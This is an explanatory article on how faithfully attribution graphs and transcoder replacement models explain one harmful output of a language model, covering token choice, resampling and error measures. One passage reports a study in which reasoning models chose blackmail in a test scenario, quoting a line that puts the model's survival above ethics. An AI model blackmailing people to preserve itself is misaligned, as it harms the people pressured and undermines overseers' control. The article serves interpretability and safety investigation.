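# How faithfully attribution graphs explain a single harmful output of a language model

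## What an attribution graph is and which model it describes

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model produced one small piece of text, usually a word or part of a word. Its nodes stand for the words of the prompt, concepts active inside the model and the words it might write next. Its arrows show how strongly each node influenced the others. The method comes from mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain the inner workings of neural networks in terms people can understand. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic developed its current form in March 2025.

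One reason to make an attribution graph is to find out how a model came to write something harmful, such as working malware or instructions for a poison. The text itself doesn't show which concepts were active in the network, or which of them led to the harmful word. Finding that out requires looking inside the deployed model, meaning the network that wrote the text. An attribution graph is one way to do this, but analysts draw it from a more readable substitute that imitates parts of the deployed model. The graph can therefore describe the substitute correctly and still be wrong about the deployed model.

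### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters. Given a prompt, it computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and outputs one token. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation, so a reply (called the completion) of a few hundred words takes several hundred predictions. An attribution graph covers one of these predictions, and the token it explains is called the target token.

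Each token of the prompt starts as a long list of numbers, called its embedding, and passes through a stack of layers. Every layer computes something from the current list and adds the result to it, so the list at any depth is the embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*). Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and speak of layers reading from it and writing to it. Attribution depends on this additive structure because one can ask how much each layer contributed to the sum.

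Two kinds of layer write to the stream. Attention layers move information between token positions. At the end of "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model predicts the next token from the position of "is", using information that attention has moved there from the position of "Dallas". The attention pattern records how much each position draws on each earlier one. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work within a single position. They consist of neurons, simple units that each respond to some combination of the numbers in the stream and then write back to it. A neuron's response is not proportional to its input, which makes it hard to trace a contribution through an MLP layer.

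### From neurons to features

Individual neurons often explain little as nodes in a graph because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. The directions that represent different concepts then have to overlap, so measuring one concept picks up a little of the others. This interference is limited as long as most concepts are absent from most texts, because two overlapping concepts seldom occur together.

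A transcoder is meant to undo the mixing. It is a much wider substitute for an MLP layer, trained to predict the layer's output from the layer's input while keeping only a few units active at a time. Those units are the features of an attribution graph. Each has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly it responds to the residual stream, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the stream in proportion to that response. To interpret a feature, a researcher reads passages that activate it strongly and looks for a pattern. Dunefsky and colleagues did this blind for 50 random transcoder features from a small open model and found a clear pattern in 41.

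Transcoders come in two main designs. A per-layer transcoder (PLT) replaces one MLP layer. The features of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) read from the residual stream at one layer but contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, which shortens the chains in the resulting graph. Anthropic's CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. A readable graph is possible only because all but a tiny share of them are inactive on any given token.

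Features respond to single concepts more cleanly than neurons do, but not always. In *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the graph for a prompt about the basketball player Michael Jordan includes a feature that fires more strongly on the word "synergy" than on the player's name. The case against neurons has also weakened. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 openly available transcoders and found that many features are near copies of single neurons. In the later layers, these copies account for roughly half of all feature activity. They also tend to reappear more consistently than other features when someone retrains the transcoder from a different random start.

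Neurons did much worse than transcoder features on narrow concepts. When Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to particular two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature fired on the phrase itself in about three quarters of cases, and the best neuron in almost none. So the features that match no single neuron capture concepts that neurons miss, but another training run might not have produced them. Someone reading a graph of a harmful output has reason to ask whether the explanation depends on these features or on ones that correspond to neurons.

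### Five objects between the output and the diagram

Between a harmful output and the picture that a reader eventually sees there are five objects, each made from the one before.

The chain starts with the deployed model, which wrote the text. The analyst picks one target token and studies the single run of the network that produced it, so the analysis leaves out the model's computation for the rest of the completion.

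The replacement model is the deployed model with transcoders in place of its MLP layers and its attention layers unchanged. It loses whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce, and these errors compound because each layer works on the output of the layers below it. Ameisen and colleagues built such a model for a small 18-layer research network, and their best version matched the original's most likely next token on only half of the test prompts.

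To bring the surrogate closer to the deployed model, analysts correct it separately for each prompt, producing a local replacement model. This model uses the deployed model's attention patterns on that prompt, along with the scaling factors that keep the network's numbers in range, and holds both fixed. At every layer and token position, it also adds back the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's prediction. Its output then matches the deployed model's exactly. The analyst assumes that the surrogate also reaches this output through the same internal steps, but the corrections guarantee the match, so it is no evidence for this assumption. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and may differ from it elsewhere.

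A full graph of the local replacement model is too big to read, because even a short prompt can yield millions of edges. Software therefore prunes it to the nodes and edges that most influence the output. This discards many weak contributions, on the assumption that they matter little even when added together.

The graph still typically contains hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so an analyst simplifies it by hand into a diagram of a few labelled boxes joined by arrows. Each box, called a supernode, holds a group of features with related meanings. The diagram omits the differences between features in the same box, and readers have to trust the analyst's labels. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) call the diagrams in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications". Ameisen and colleagues publish several scores for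 how much of the computation a graph captures, but they chose not to score the diagrams, because these often leave out parts that are necessary but uninteresting. A good score printed beside a diagram measures the graph it was made from, not the diagram itself.

### Nodes and edges, with Dallas as the example

The best-known attribution graph explains a harmless output. It shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku comes to write "Austin" after the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". A person would work this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. Lindsey and colleagues drew the graph to find out whether the model does the same or has memorised a similar sentence.

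The graph has four types of node. Each token of the prompt, such as "Dallas" or "capital", has its own node. A feature node stands for one feature at one token position, so a feature that fires on two tokens gets two nodes. In this example, the feature nodes include features for Dallas, Texas and the idea of a capital. They also include output features, which raise the logits of particular tokens and which the researchers labelled "say a capital" and "say Austin". Output nodes hold the logits of the most likely next tokens. Error nodes each hold the transcoders' error at one layer and position, which is the same correction that makes the local replacement model match the original model. An error node has outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, so any path traced back to it ends there without an explanation.

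An edge measures the direct effect of one node on another within the local replacement model. For two features, a source s and a target t, Ameisen and colleagues define it as

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is how active the source is on this prompt and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection. In the simplest case, two features at the same position with no attention in between, w depends only on how well the decoder vector of the source lines up with the encoder vector of the target (their dot product). Dunefsky and colleagues pointed out the advantage of this. The connection is the same for every prompt and only the activity changes. In a full graph, w also includes routes that pass through the frozen attention patterns to a later token. Effects that run through a third feature are not part of the edge, and show up as paths of several edges.

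Because everything between features is now linear, the edges arriving at a feature add up to its total input. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Texas feature has a total input of 10, with 6 from Dallas features, 1 from the word "state" and 3 from error nodes. The Dallas features then supplied 60 percent of the input, and 30 percent has no known origin. Edges can also be negative. In the Michael Jordan graph, features for the player activate features related to basketball, which raise the logit for "basketball" and lower the one for "football".

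Even with a good transcoder, what an edge can show is limited. Shi and colleagues note that the calculation starts from a target feature that is already active and ignores the threshold it had to cross, so a large edge does not establish that the source caused the target to activate. The attention patterns are also frozen, so an edge can show that information travelled from the position of "Dallas" to the end of the sentence, but not why the model attended to that position.

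In the Dallas graph, the main path is the two-step route, which runs from Dallas to Texas, and then from Texas and "capital" together to "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues also found signs of a shortcut operating alongside it. They then tested this explanation on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features taken from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

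An attribution graph describes how a model processes one prompt. In a joint 2025 post on the state of circuit research, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, with colleagues from several laboratories, call these graphs "execution traces". A graph can show how a model got from Dallas to Austin, but it does not directly show how the model stores facts about capitals in general. That may be enough for someone investigating a single harmful reply, but a graph of one bad reply is weak grounds for predicting the next.

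### Origins and tools

Dunefsky and colleagues first traced a single prompt back through transcoder features in 2024. They started from one feature, found the earlier features that contributed most to it, then did the same for those features, and so on back towards the prompt. They used small models, with at most 1.4 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). Anthropic published its two papers on 27 March 2025. Ameisen and colleagues extended the approach to cross-layer transcoders and described the method in full, while Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

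Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced in May of that year a free software library that lets outsiders make their own graphs, along with an interface on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the library, which handles models of up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion for earlier open software. It does not train transcoders, so that requires other programs. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) describe one in *CLT-Forge* and used it to train a cross-layer transcoder for a one-billion-parameter Llama model in 17 hours on a single machine with eight graphics processors. In April 2026 Neuronpedia added graphs that include attention, but only for one small model, Qwen3-1.7B (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse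 Transformers*).

All these tools need the weights of the model under study and transcoders that fit it. For a closed commercial model, generally only the developer and people it grants access can draw the graph. An outsider who wants to judge a graph of a harmful output from such a model has to rely on what the developer publishes.

### What Anthropic claims for the graphs

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic write that "we cannot use attribution graphs to draw conclusions with certainty" about the underlying model, because the graphs come from the replacement model. They treat a graph as a source of hypotheses. Confidence has to come from interventions, in which a researcher changes the activity of some features inside the deployed model and checks whether the effects agree with the graph, as in the Dallas tests. Even agreement is only evidence that the graph has captured something real,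 and the graph may still have missed other mechanisms.

Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published case studies from these successes. They offer the studies as existence proofs, evidence that a certain mechanism operates in a certain context, and do not claim that it operates elsewhere. Someone investigating a particular harmful output cannot choose the prompt this way, so the graph may well fail to give satisfying insight.

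## Choosing which token of the harmful output to trace

Someone investigating a harmful output cannot choose the prompt, but has to choose which token of the reply to trace, because each token would need its own graph. The library that Hanna and colleagues built handles any behaviour that one can express as a single next-token prediction, which excludes writing malware. In one of their main examples, Ameisen and colleagues avoided the problem by using an answer shorter than most harmful replies. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", their research model completed the acronym with "DAG", which is a single token in its vocabulary, so one graph covered the whole answer.

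For a longer reply, the probability of the whole text is a product of the separate predictions:

P(x₁ … xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

The probability of each output token depends on the user's prompt and, from the second token on, on the model's own earlier words. In a graph for the fiftieth output token, the first 49 are input nodes like the user's words, and a path can end at any of them. Suppose a graph for one word in a recipe for poison leads back mainly to "Step 1:". The graph may be right, but the model also wrote "Step 1:", and explaining that takes another graph. Tracing an early token leads back to the user's words more directly, but a late token is closer to the harmful content.

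### Where a reply commits and where it becomes harmful

The simplest target is the first token of the reply, where every input node belongs to the prompt because the model has written nothing yet. This works well if the reply opens with a clear sign of compliance or refusal, such as "Sure" or "Sorry", but many openings are less clear. "I" can begin both "I can't help with that" and "I'd start by", so a graph for "I" may reveal little about why the model went on to comply. In reasoning models, the first token of the visible answer may also depend on hundreds of tokens in the chain of thought that precedes it.

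Another option is the token where the text turns harmful. This can mean that the text so far is already harmful, or that it is still harmless but makes a harmful ending very likely. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), by the Qwen Team at Alibaba, uses a test for each. The team was training a filter that checks replies while a model is still writing them, and needed to know where unsafe replies become unsafe. Several language models continued each unsafe reply from every prefix (the text up to a given token), and the team flagged the token if at least 85 percent of the finished replies were unsafe or controversial. Another model then judged whether the prefix alone was harmful. The boundary was the first token to meet both conditions. The team added the second test because a model may write something harmful after a harmless token, so continuations alone would overstate the risk of that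 token.

A filter can reasonably ignore those early tokens, but an investigator may care about them most. If nearly every continuation of "Here are the steps" is harmful, then a harmful output was almost certain before the model wrote anything dangerous. An investigator also needs continuations from the deployed model, not a mixture of other models, because the question is what the deployed model would have done.

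Some replies become harmful so gradually that no single token stands out. *ADTGuard* (2026) describes another filter of this type and includes a 236-token reply that makes a series of mocking suggestions in reassuring language. The filter's risk score rose as the suggestions accumulated, and it flagged the reply at token 105, a piece of Markdown formatting that came after four of the suggestions. A graph for that token would probably explain why the model was formatting a list rather than why it made the suggestions.

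### Why the most surprising token may not matter

A quick way to pick a target would be to find the token the model was least likely to write. The standard measure is surprise, the negative logarithm of a token's probability. It is convenient because the surprises of the tokens add up to the surprise of the whole text.

In an invented example, a model's reply to a harmful request opens with "Sure thing. Here is", and the five tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.10, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.98. Their product is about 0.067, so the model would open this way about one time in fifteen. The total surprisal, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of that product, is 3.90 bits. The second token, "thing", accounts for 3.32 bits, or about 85 percent.

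But "thing" was unlikely only because the model usually writes a comma there, as in "Sure, here is", and it complies either way. To find out which token mattered, suppose the analyst has the model continue many times from each point and counts the replies that end in harm. The results might look like this:

| Token | Probability | Share of surprise | Harm rate before the token | Harm rate after it |
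|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.95 | 2% | 74% | 78% |
| thing | 0.10 | 85% | 78% | 78% |
| . | 0.90 | 4% | 78% | 78% |
| Here | 0.80 | 8% | 78% | 95% |
| is | 0.98 | 1% | 95% | 95% |

The largest change comes at "Here", which accounts for only 8 percent of the surprise. The model would have written something else there, such as "But", one time in five, and 90 percent of those replies would have ended harmlessly.

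Surprise does set an upper limit on how far a token can raise the harm rate. The rate before a token is an average over everything the model might have written next, weighted by probability. If H is the harm rate and p the probability of the token, then

H(before) ≥ p × H(after)

so a token can multiply the harm rate by at most 1/p. For "Here" the limit is 1.25, and the actual increase was a factor of about 1.22. "Thing" could have taken the rate all the way to 100 percent and left it where it was.

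This limit means that a single token the model was almost certain to write cannot be a sharp turn towards harm, although many small increases can add up. If the harm rate is already close to 100 percent before the first token, the reply contains no turning point. The explanation then has to come from the prompt, and the first token is a natural one to trace.

Probabilities can therefore help narrow the search. To improve a model's answers, *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) picks branching points in a first attempt according to the model's confidence, samples new continuations from those points and takes a majority vote. An investigator could select candidate tokens in a similar way, but would still need to resample to find out which ones changed the outcome.

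### Finding the turning point by resampling

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, developed a detailed version of this method. They had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, answer a question by taking the most likely token at every step. They then went back through the answer. At each position they considered up to ten tokens that had a probability of at least 5 percent, inserted each in turn and generated 30 continuations. This yields a distribution of final answers, o(t,w), for each token w at position t. Weighting those by the probability of each token gives the distribution for the position as a whole:

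o(t) = Σ p(w | earlier tokens) × o(t,w), summed over the tokens w

To study harm, an investigator would replace the final answer with a judge's verdict on whether the reply is harmful. Then o(t) is the harm rate before the token and o(t,w) is the rate after it, as in the table.

In one example, the model had to identify an American actress. The correct name was the most common answer until token 34, where the model wrote a different actress's name, and from then on nearly all continuations gave the wrong answer. In a physics problem, the outcome depended on the first digit of a number, where "9" had a probability of 54 percent and "8" had 29 percent. Some of the tokens that changed the outcome look trivial, such as an opening bracket.

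Many texts had no detectable fork. The share with at least one abrupt change ranged from zero on a coin-flip puzzle to 63 percent on a letter-joining task, and was 7 percent for short stories, the only open-ended writing tested. None of the seven tasks involved harmful requests, and Bigelow and colleagues only suggest that a single token might tip a model into harmful language. If harmful replies behave like the stories, most will not have a detectable fork.

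More direct evidence comes from models that blackmail someone in a test scenario. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) collected 20 chains of thought leading to blackmail from each of four reasoning models and generated 100 continuations per sentence. Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" had almost no effect on whether the model blackmailed, while sentences that formed a plan had more. An investigator who traced the most alarming sentence would probably have picked one with little influence on the outcome.

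Macar and colleagues also found that after resampling removes an idea, the model often restates it a little later, which makes the removed sentence seem unimportant. They therefore resampled repeatedly until the idea no longer reappeared. *Thought Anchors* (2025) counts only replacements that differ in meaning from the original, because a replacement with the same meaning reveals little about the original's importance. The same applies to single tokens, so replacing "Sure" with "Certainly" won't show whether the decision to comply mattered.

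Full resampling took Bigelow and colleagues about a million tokens for each text they analysed, although this cost only about two dollars at GPT-3.5 prices. A coarse search requires less sampling. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) took failed attempts at competition maths by a small Qwen model, cut each at ten evenly spaced points and sampled 16 continuations from each cut. In the attempts it shows, the success rate was high for early cuts, then fell sharply and stayed low. An investigator could use the same method to find where the rate of harmful continuations rises sharply, then resample token by token within that stretch.

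With few samples, though, chance alone can produce an apparent turning point. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) drew eight continuations per prefix in a study of maths reasoning, and warns against treating eight out of eight as certain. For that result, the 95 percent Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion, extends down to 68 percent. The rise from 78 to 95 percent in the invented example would be indistinguishable from chance with eight samples per prefix, but fairly clear with a hundred. *Forking Fast* (2026) needs fewer samples because it assumes that the outcome distribution is stable over long stretches and changes abruptly between them, so neighbouring positions can share samples.

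*Conserved Verdicts* also continued from the original token IDs instead of retokenizing the text. The same text can sometimes split into tokens in more than one way, and a model given a different split is not continuing from the same prefix. Anyone who may later have to explain an output should therefore store its tokens, the full prompt and the sampling settings.

### Which output to explain at that position

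After choosing a position, the analyst must decide which possible next tokens to explain. By default, Hanna and colleagues' library, circuit-tracer, traces the smallest set of tokens that makes up 95 percent of the probability, up to a maximum of ten. It then prunes the graph using Ameisen and colleagues' algorithm, which weights each output by its probability.

These defaults can make an unlikely token hard to investigate. Suppose the model wrote "thing" in the invented reply with a probability of 0.10, when the comma had a probability of 0.85. The graph would have two output nodes, and the comma would get nearly 90 percent of the weight. Most of what survived pruning would explain the comma, which the model did not write. A sampled token with a probability of 0.03 could be missing from the graph.

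The remedy is to name the target explicitly. Version 0.4.0 of circuit-tracer, released in February 2026, added the option to trace any chosen token or the difference between two, according to Decode Research's *Releases* page. Hanna and colleagues had already described tracing differences in a November 2025 paper, so users of older versions may need to check what their copy supports.

Tracing the difference between two tokens' logits is often more informative than tracing one token. At temperature 1, this difference equals the log of the ratio of the tokens' probabilities. If "Here" has a probability of 0.80 and "But" has 0.15, the difference is ln(0.80/0.15), or about 1.7. Anything that raises both logits equally, such as a feature for the start of a sentence, cancels out. The graph then explains why the model favoured "Here" over "But", which is closer to explaining why it complied.

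A good contrast token can be hard to find. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for one in each of 926 failures by small Qwen models on standard tests. In one failure, the user had forbidden commas and the model wrote one where "and" would have been fine. Their attribution method was different and did not use transcoders, but they faced the same choice of target. Four language models proposed the first token that went wrong, and people checked the proposals. Substituting the contrast token had to put the reply back on a correct path, and the wrong token's logit had to exceed the contrast token's by more than 1, making the wrong token at least 2.7 times as likely. Depending on the test, only 17 to 41 percent of failures yielded a pair that met these conditions. Tan and colleagues left errors that build up over several steps to future work.

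For a harmful reply, a refusal or a safe answer takes the place of the correct path, and resampling can show whether a proposed contrast token leads to one. The condition on the logit gap is harder to apply to harmful replies. Tan and colleagues had the models always take the most likely token, but a deployed chatbot usually samples and may write a token that had a lower logit than the alternative. The logit of "Thing" is about 2.1 lower than the comma's, so a graph of that difference would explain why the model favoured the comma.

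Published test results may not carry over to tokens that the original model considered unlikely. Ameisen and colleagues found that their replacement model matched the original's top choice half the time, but they tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly and with less than 80 percent confidence. They wanted to exclude "boring" tokens, but this selection also excluded every token that the original considered unlikely.

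### What the random draw leaves unexplained

An attribution graph explains logits, which determine the probabilities from which the software draws a token at random. Suppose someone sends the same prompt a hundred times, and 95 replies begin with "Sure" and five with "Sorry". The network did the same calculation before the first token every time, so the graph is the same for all hundred replies. It can show why "Sure" had a probability of 0.95, but not why a particular reply began with "Sorry", because that depended on the random number.

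The choice of token also depends on the sampling temperature. The software divides the logits by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a lower temperature favours the leading token. If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20 at a temperature of 1, lowering it to 0.5 changes them to about 0.94 and 0.06. An explanation of the logits also explains the choice only at a temperature of zero, because the model then always takes the top token.

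For a rare harmful output, it is useful to explain why the harmful token had any appreciable probability. A token with a 1 percent chance of being drawn in one conversation will be drawn about 10,000 times over a million similar requests. Small chances also accumulate within a reply. Bigelow and colleagues estimated that, for most of the texts they studied, the model had a more than 80 percent chance of drawing at least one token that would have substantially changed the likely outcome. A graph of a harmful token should therefore report the token's probability, because explaining why a model wrote a token it would nearly always write is different from explaining why a token had a 1 percent chance of being written.

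## Building the replacement model and measuring its error

Once the analyst has a target token, the analyst needs a set of transcoders that fit the deployed model. Training them takes more compute than any other step of the method, but the same set works for any prompt, so most investigations will use transcoders trained earlier on text unrelated to the incident. The graph can explain only as much as those transcoders capture on the harmful prompt.

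### The equations of a cross-layer transcoder

A CLT predicts the output of every MLP layer in the network. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues trained, an encoder matrix E(ℓ) at each layer ℓ first converts the residual stream x(ℓ) into a list of feature activities a(ℓ):

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU( E(ℓ) x(ℓ) )

Multiplying by E(ℓ) gives every feature a raw score. JumpReLU then sets the score to zero unless it exceeds the feature's threshold. With a threshold of 2, a score of 1.9 becomes 0 and a score of 2.1 stays at 2.1.

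The CLT then predicts the MLP output at layer ℓ by adding up what the active features at that layer and all earlier ones write to it:

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Each D is a decoder matrix. The prediction for layer 3 has one term each for the features of layers 1, 2 and 3. A feature at layer 1 needs a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to.

Training adjusts all these matrices to make the sum of two quantities as small as possible. One is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the predictions and the true MLP outputs y(ℓ):

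L(reconstruction) = Σ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖², summed over layers

The other is a sparsity penalty, which keeps the number of active features low:

L(sparsity) = λ Σ tanh( c × ‖d(i)‖ × a(i) ), summed over all features i

Here a(i) is the activity of feature i, d(i) is all its decoder vectors joined end to end, and λ and c are constants that the researchers choose. The tanh function rises steeply at first and then levels off at 1. An input of 1 gives 0.76 and an input of 3 gives 0.995, so a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, and the penalty works roughly as a count of active features. The penalty includes the decoder length because training could otherwise shrink every activity and lengthen the decoder vectors to compensate, which would lower the penalty and change nothing else.

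A larger λ leaves fewer features active and makes the errors larger. Ameisen and colleagues aimed for an average in the low hundreds of active features per token because graphs at that level looked interpretable. The size of the error therefore depends partly on their choice to favour readable graphs.

Nothing in either loss refers to the token that the model finally writes. The squared error counts every direction in the MLP output equally, whether or not it affects the next token. If a layer writes a faint signal that tips the model from refusing to complying, a CLT can miss that signal at almost no cost. Rare concepts have a similar problem, because a feature that would help on one text in a million barely reduces the average loss. Ameisen and colleagues give limited dictionary size as one reason for the remaining error: their CLTs are too small to have a feature for every concept the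 model may know. ("Dictionary" is the usual name for a learned set of features.)

### Per-layer transcoders and the cost of training

A per-layer transcoder uses the same encoder but only one decoder matrix, so its prediction is ŷ(ℓ) = D(ℓ) a(ℓ). Each layer's transcoder can be trained separately.

For a model with 16 MLP layers, a set of PLTs needs 16 decoder matrices, while a CLT with the same number of features needs 16 + 15 + … + 1 = 136. However, a CLT needs fewer features to reach a given quality. With equal training compute, Ameisen and colleagues found CLTs better than PLTs on some measures and about equal on others. CLTs also gave shorter explanations. In one pair of graphs for the same prompt, the average path from prompt to output was 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with PLTs, although the deployed model may really take some of the steps that the CLT skips.

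Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, an open Google model, would take about 210 hours on a single H100, a data-centre graphics processor. For the 9-billion-parameter version, with 5 million features and three times as much text, they estimate 3,844 hours. Draye and colleagues' run on a one-billion-parameter Llama model took 136 processor-hours for about a million features.

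Training a transcoder is faster if the deployed model's internal activity is already on disk, but for the Llama run this data would have filled about 20 terabytes. Draye and colleagues compressed it to around 4, partly by rounding the numbers to eight bits. The rounding introduced an error of 12.5 percent, so a transcoder trained on the compressed data learns from slightly wrong examples.

Some deployed models may be unsuitable for transcoders. Most leading open-weight models are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small MLPs and uses only a few of them for any token. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against transcoders less than four times as wide as the layer they replace, and add that in practice this means not using transcoders on mixture-of-experts models.

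### Three ways to measure the error

The most common measure compares the transcoder's predictions with the true MLP outputs. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is

FVU = Σ ‖y − ŷ‖² / Σ ‖y − ȳ‖²

where ȳ is the average output and the sums run over many tokens. A value of 0 means perfect prediction, and a value of 1 means that the transcoder does no better than predicting the average every time. Explained variance is 1 minus this fraction. Either number shows how much of an MLP layer's output the features capture, but neither shows whether the missing part affects what the model writes.

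Papers also normalise the error in different ways, which can make figures look more comparable than they are. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports two measures for the same replacement layers. The average length of the error was below 30 percent of the average length of the output, and the explained variance was above 0.6. The first figure does not imply that the layers explained at least 70 percent of the variance, because explained variance squares the errors and subtracts the average output first.

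To test the whole replacement model at once, the analyst replaces every MLP layer, runs the model on a set of prompts and counts how often its most likely next token matches the deployed model's. This measure is easy to understand but crude, because it treats all mismatches alike, however close the prediction was, and the top token can match even when its probability has changed a lot.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the full probability distributions. If P(v) is the deployed model's probability for token v and Q(v) is the replacement model's, then

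KL = Σ P(v) × ln( P(v) / Q(v) ), summed over the vocabulary

The KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Suppose the deployed model gives "Here" a probability of 0.80 and "But" 0.15, while the replacement model gives them 0.50 and 0.45 and agrees on every other token. The top token is the same, so the replacement model passes the agreement test, but the KL divergence is 0.21, which shows that the distributions differ. The difference between the logits for "Here" and "But" has fallen from about 1.7 to 0.1, so the replacement model has lost nearly all of the preference for "Here" that the graph was supposed to explain.

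KL divergence can also miss large errors on rare harmful outputs. Suppose the deployed model gives a harmful token a probability of 1 percent and the replacement model gives it 0.01 percent, a hundredfold drop. If the other tokens keep their relative probabilities, the KL divergence is still only about 0.04, because the formula weights each token by its probability under the deployed model. An investigator should therefore check the target token's probability as well.

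These measures need not move together. Shabalin and Piotrowski, for instance, found surrogates with larger reconstruction errors but closer outputs.

### Published figures

The best-documented results are still those of Ameisen and colleagues from March 2025. For the 18-layer research model, their largest CLT had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7 percent. Haiku's CLT had nearly twice the error even though it had more features, more of them were active, and it was trained on more text (about 16 billion tokens compared with 3 billion).

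The 50 percent agreement on the top token was measured on the 18-layer model, using only tokens that the model predicted correctly but not too confidently. Agreement would probably be higher on easy tokens, such as the second half of a common phrase. CLTs did better than PLTs on this test, and both did better than a baseline that kept only the most active neurons.

Open tools have since reached a level close to the Haiku figure on small models. Draye and colleagues report explained variance of about 0.7 to 0.8 for CLTs on GPT-2 and the one-billion-parameter Llama model, leaving 20 to 30 percent unexplained. The formulas may differ, though, and these models are far smaller than Haiku, so the result doesn't imply that an outsider could build an equally good surrogate for a frontier model.

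The number of features in a transcoder can also overstate how many it uses. Shabalin and Piotrowski counted the features that fired at least once on a sample of web text, at a layer two thirds of the way through each model. In the sparser transcoders for Gemma 3, which have 262,000 features per layer, between 63 and 74 percent fired. Some of the rest may respond to text that the sample lacked, but others may never fire.

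A more basic risk of reusing someone else's transcoder is running it incorrectly. Shabalin and Piotrowski found a published Llama transcoder whose release did not state its activation function. Its FVU was 0.15 when they kept only the highest-scoring features on each token, but 0.99 when they kept every feature with a positive score. An FVU of 0.99 is about as bad as predicting the average. An analyst who guessed wrong would get a graph made up mostly of error, so it is worth reproducing a transcoder's published score before using the transcoder on an incident.

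### How errors build up across layers

A reconstruction error of 11.5 percent can coexist with only 50 percent agreement because researchers usually measure reconstruction by giving each encoder the deployed model's residual stream. In the full replacement model, each encoder instead receives an input that contains the errors of the layers below. Even a small error can switch a feature off completely if its score was just above the threshold.

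Small errors at each layer can add up to a large one. The CLT for the research model covers 17 MLP layers. If each layer had an independent 4 percent chance of spoiling the prediction, the replacement model would predict correctly about half the time, since 0.96 to the power of 17 is 0.50. Real errors are not independent and may cancel or reinforce one another, so this calculation only indicates the scale.

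Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, measured how errors build up across layers in a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They used the model's prediction loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the actual next token, which was 2.71 for the original model. Replacing one MLP layer with a transcoder raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19, and replacing all four raised it by 0.56 to 0.99. Four times the single-layer increase would be 0.52 to 0.76, so the errors together raised the loss somewhat more than the sum of their separate effects.

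Bushnaq and colleagues interpreted such increases in loss by finding when the original model had the same loss during training. With an increase of 0.13, the loss equaled the original model's after about 27 percent of its training computation, and with an increase of 0.31, it equaled the loss after 8 percent. By this standard, even the best single replacement was equivalent to removing a good deal of the model's training, and replacing all four layers made the model worse than it had been at 8 percent.

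Unlike Anthropic, Bushnaq and colleagues trained these transcoders to match the model's final output instead of each layer's. This let them train some sets with correct inputs at every layer and others with the errors of earlier layers passed on. Under its own training conditions, the first kind increased the loss by as little as 0.18 and the second by as little as 0.32. When Bushnaq and colleagues swapped the conditions, the increases rose to between 2.9 and 3.5 for the first kind and between 1.6 and 2.2 for the second. CLTs showed the same pattern. The transcoders trained with errors had apparently learned to compensate for one another's mistakes, which improves the final output without making them imitate the MLP layers any better.

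For an attribution graph, transcoders need to work well on the inputs they would receive in the deployed model. The local replacement model adds back what the transcoders fail to reconstruct at every layer, so each encoder receives those inputs and errors don't build up. A poor result from the full replacement model therefore doesn't make the feature activities in a graph wrong, but it does show how heavily the local model depends on corrections that the graph can't explain.

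### Why an average says little about one harmful prompt

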